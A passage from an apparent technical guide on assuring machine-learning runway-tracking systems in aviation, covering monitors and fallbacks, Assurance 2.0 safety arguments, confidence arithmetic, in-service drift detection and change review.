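In the branch for a 45-metre runway, for example, the monitor compares the aircraft's position with surveyed coordinates. It hands over to the fallback at 13.8 metres from the centreline when the aircraft points 2 degrees off the runway heading. If the survey puts the centreline 3 metres too far to one side, the monitor hands over 3 metres late on that side. In the worst case, the fallback stops the drift with a wheel 3 metres off the runway. If the team also used the survey to judge its flight tests, the test report would still show every wheel on the runway.

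### Trusting the network or the system around it

Reviewers disagree about where the strongest evidence should be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and favour the latter. They think making the network itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and that attempts to do so typically provide little credible assurance. Because nobody knows exactly how a network works, they want engineers to treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs.

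*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this the dependability perspective. The paper states that, as a consequence, nobody can assure the accuracy of a learned perception system's picture of the world.

The 2025 position paper is two pages long and contains no data, but its advice suits the runway system. A satellite monitor and a radio-beam fallback can protect the aircraft without anyone understanding the network's weights. The monitor also reacts to the aircraft's position whatever caused the deviation, so it covers some causes that nobody thought to list.

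The arithmetic in the example branch supports the opposing view that a safety argument still needs strong evidence about the network. The monitor and fallback together fail in 10 of every million sustained errors. If the team claimed nothing about the network, it would have to assume a sustained error on every landing, and the risk would be 10⁻⁵ per landing, ten thousand times the target. A poor network would also make loss of steering more common, because each rejection of its output uses up a fallback.

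Where there is no usable satellite signal or radio beam, the monitor also has to find the runway in an image, and that may take another network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this in their 2024 report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, which concludes that perception needs both kinds of assurance and that nobody can prove two such systems fail independently.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) calls for much the same evidence about the network as EASA's learning assurance, and for monitoring in service to detect drift. It also describes a method for turning concerns, such as wrong labels or differences between synthetic and real images, into testable requirements. Researchers tried this method on a driverless regional train. The method does not quantify the risk of the whole system.

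The team needs the network's tested error rate for the runway system's budget, but once they have shown that it is one in 10,000, further work on the monitor and the fallback is more useful than further work on the network.

### A review of the 2026 runway argument

The study by Paul and colleagues is a good one for a reviewer to practice on because it is short and prints its requirements in full. It is a research example and carries a notice at the front that it is not FAA policy. Nobody has submitted it for approval, so the findings below are not grounds for rejecting a product.

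| Finding | What it attacks | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover heading angle but not lateral position | The premise that the requirements are complete | A requirement for sideways distance, with a largest acceptable error |
| All the images come from one simulated camera at one runway | The step from the test results to a three-camera system on other runways | Images from each camera on many runways, including real ones |
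| The combined model's test error is about 15.7 at night and 2.7 under overcast | Any claim that the network performs well enough in all four conditions | An error limit for each condition, or a ban on night landings |
| The disagreement rule never triggers if all three units make the same error | The premise that requirements mitigate every failure condition | A monitor with a different source of position |
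| Nobody can prove that the list of failure conditions is complete | The premise that the safety assessment found them all | Protection that does not depend on the list |

The gap in the requirements would be the easiest to close. As printed, they allow an aircraft to roll parallel to the centreline with a wheel on the grass, because its heading error is zero. They also cover both the approach and the landing, but in all the images the aircraft is already moving along the runway.

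The camera problem could stop the system from working. The simulated camera was on the right wing, but the proposed aircraft has cameras on the nose and both wings. Suppose the wing cameras are each 5 metres from the aircraft's centreline, and all three units use the network trained on right-wing images. When the aircraft is on the runway centreline, the right unit reports 0 metres, the nose unit about 5 metres left and the left unit about 10, because each camera is further left than the network expects. Because all three readings differ, the flight management system announces a failure after ten cycles, even though the landing is normal. The team would have to either train a network for each camera or correct for each camera's position, and then test each unit separately.

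The night score is hard to interpret because it adds squared errors in distance and angle. If the outputs are in metres and degrees, and nearly all the error is in distance, a score of 15.7 means a typical error of about 4 metres, which equals the whole tolerance in the earlier example. The overcast score would mean about 1.7 metres. The combined model trained on all four lighting conditions in the test, so its scores don't measure how well it would work in a fifth, such as fog, although the study presents it as generalising across lighting conditions.

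The last row of the table needs the most judgement, as Paul and colleagues concede. Under Assurance 2.0, a team that cannot refute this defeater has to show that the remaining risk is negligible, and reviewing the list again would not show that. An independent monitor of the aircraft's position would help a great deal, because it can detect drift without identifying the cause.

### Putting a number on confidence in the whole argument

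Engineers have tried for years to calculate how confident a reader should be in a complete safety case. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives one example of the risk of expressing confidence in words and another of the risk of relying on numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

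The simplest proposals work upwards from the evidence. One multiplies the confidence in each sub-claim:

**confidence in a claim = product of the confidences in its sub-claims**

The other adds up the doubts, and remains safe if the sub-claims are related:

**doubt about a claim = sum of the doubts about its sub-claims**

If an argument has five sub-claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, multiplying those confidences gives 77 per cent for the top claim. Adding up the five doubts and subtracting the total from 100 per cent gives 75. With fifty sub-claims, the results are 8 per cent and zero. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both methods but no longer do so for general use, because confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works.

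Their new method starts by identifying how the sub-claims are related. If testing and code analysis both support the same claim, they may remove different concerns, so confidence can rise. For example, if each leaves a 10 per cent doubt and what they miss is independent, together they leave a 1 per cent doubt. Sub-claims that cover different circumstances, such as day and night, need different treatment. Other researchers use networks of conditional probabilities, or theories that represent missing evidence separately from contrary evidence.

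The best-known objection comes from Graydon and Holloway at NASA. According to Rushby (2017), they examined 12 proposals, changed the proposers' own examples, and got implausible results from every one. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a safety case as a collection of evidence and ignoring its reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids the known counterexamples, partly because they calculate only after the argument has passed a logic check and a search for defeaters. Their 2024 paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* treats probability as one of four views of a case, alongside logical soundness, debate and residual risk.

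That order is sensible, but the inputs are still people's opinions, and small doubts matter enormously at aviation's targets. Suppose a team is 95 per cent confident that the risk of an excursion is one in a billion landings. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because of slippery runways, the risk is one in 100,000. The average risk is:

**0.95 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per landing**

This is 500 times the target. The team would need a doubt of less than one in 10,000 to keep the contribution from a wrong argument below 10⁻⁹, and nobody can establish that by judgement. A single confidence figure is therefore a poor pass mark. It is more useful for comparing parts of an argument. For example, it could show that another month of work on runway grip would remove more doubt than another month of camera tests.

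### What must continue after approval

An approved argument depends on facts that can change, such as the paint on a runway or the coating on a lens. The 2026 paper on continuous certification finds that practical guidance for the in-service phase is still vague or leaves the process to developers and operators. The team should therefore write its own plan and agree it with the authority before approval.

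#### Recording and reporting

The aircraft should record every alarm, disagreement and handover, with the conditions and the software version. It should also record a random sample of landings that seemed normal. Otherwise the log will omit errors that the monitor missed. After the flight, engineers can compare the network's positions with a corrected satellite track.

The team can use service data to test some claims quickly. If the claimed rate of one sustained error in 10,000 landings is right, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft making 4,000 landings a day should have about 12 such errors in 30 days. The team cannot test the target of one in a billion this way, so it needs earlier warnings, such as how close the aircraft came to the runway edge during each handover.

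The team also has to decide which events operators must report, to whom and how soon. Each event may be a new defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to general-purpose AI models, recommends having a plan for investigating defeaters found after deployment, starting with the most significant.

#### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change that makes old test results less relevant. In data drift, the images change, for example when an airport installs brighter lights. In concept drift, the correct answer for a similar image changes, for example when an airport moves the centreline and leaves the old paint visible.

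Fleet averages can hide a sharp rise in errors on a single runway. Suppose a fleet makes 600 landings a month on each of 200 runways, and new paint on one runway raises the network's error rate there from one in 10,000 landings to one in 100. The fleet's monthly error count rises only from 12 to about 18, and chance alone would produce a count that high about one month in 16. But the repainted runway has six errors in 600 landings, where the team expected 0.06.

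The team should decide in advance how to respond. If it suspends any runway with two sustained errors in a month, it will catch this problem quickly. It will also suspend a normal runway about once every three months, which is probably acceptable.

#### Deciding what a change reopens

When the camera, data, weights or software changes, the team must review every claim whose evidence came from the old version. It can find those claims quickly only if it has linked each claim to the exact versions used to produce its evidence.

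| Change | Claims to reopen | Claims that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The network's error rate, the limits of any monitor that reads its internal values, and causes of failure it shares with other parts | Failure rates of the radio and satellite equipment |
| New lens, sensor or image software | Identical image processing in testing and flight, the network's error rate, and the image monitor's cut-offs | The runway survey and the fallback |
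| Corrected labels or survey coordinates | Every test result that used the old values, and the monitor's position check if it used them | Equipment failure rates |
| A new runway | The operating domain, the survey, and the assumptions about width and grip | Results on the other runways |
| A new onboard computer | The match with the tested model, and every response time | The review of the training images |

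New training images don't change anything on the aircraft until someone retrains the network. But if they show a condition missing from the old ones, that gap is a defeater for the safety argument of the network already in service.

Better average accuracy is not enough to approve new weights. Suppose the old network was wrong on 50 of 10,000 test images and the new one is wrong on 30. The new network may have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 20 new ones, perhaps all in low sun. Engineers should examine each image that only the new network gets wrong. They can then run the new network in shadow mode, in which it processes real landings but the approved version alone controls the steering.

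### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

A dynamic assurance case links claims to data from service, so that new evidence can strengthen a claim or show that it needs attention. Ordinary runtime monitors mostly report whether the system broke a limit. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) add an estimate of how well a component performs in each situation and how much evidence supports that estimate.

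CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night". For each one, it counts successes and failures and, with its neutral starting assumption, calculates:

**estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (observations + 2)**

**uncertainty = 2 ÷ (observations + 2)**

With no observations, the estimate is 50 per cent and the uncertainty is 1, its maximum. If the system estimates an 80 per cent chance that it is raining, it adds 0.8 of each result to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. CUBICS then combines the situations according to how often each occurs.

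Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles across eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates moved towards the true rates and stayed more uncertain in rare situations. The team then tested an object detector on a public collection of road images. These are some of the results for finding people:

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
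|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% | 0.08 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. When CUBICS combined all the situations, the estimate was still 65 per cent, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled figure. CUBICS is therefore useful for showing where performance is weak or evidence is thin, rather than for improving the overall estimate.

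The fog result rests on only 22 people, and some may appear in the same image, so they may not be 22 independent tests. Herd and colleagues treat the result mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict use. But if the observations were independent, the upper end of a 95 per cent range would be only about 45 per cent, which already suggests a real weakness.

The method would need care on an aircraft. After 100 error-free landings on a wet runway in low sun, the formula still gives a failure rate of about 1 per cent, mostly because of its starting assumption. Dividing the domain finely makes this worse because each combination gets fewer landings. The sample domain for the runway network has 65,536 combinations, so a fleet making 1.46 million landings a year would average only 22 a year in each.

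CUBICS also never discounts old results. If a network makes 10,000 good landings and then fails on 10 of the next 100 because the camera lens has deteriorated, the estimated failure rate is about 0.1 per cent, although the current rate is closer to 10 per cent. Conditions missing from the list of situations do not appear at all. The team would have to add a separate check for drift and keep a broad "other" category for landings that fit none of the listed situations. Herd and colleagues have so far tested single components on road scenes, so CUBICS is promising for organising service data but not yet proven as a basis for an aircraft's safety case.

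### Questions for a reviewer

| Question | Sign that the answer is poor |
|---|---|
| What would make this claim false? | The team lists only objections it has already answered |
| Do the tests match the claimed conditions? | The report gives one error rate and no count of landings in rain or low sun |
| Do the requirements cover every output that steers the aircraft? | A requirement says "compute" but sets no largest error |
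| What catches an error that all the networks share? | The team points to the number of cameras |
| Which assumptions support more than one claim? | Each team has its own list, and nobody has compared them |
| What protects the aircraft from a cause nobody listed? | The team offers to review the list again |
| What would have lowered the confidence figure? | Nobody can name a test result that would have done so |
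| How will the team learn about errors the monitor missed? | The aircraft records only alarms |
| Which claims does the next update reopen? | "None, because average accuracy improved" |
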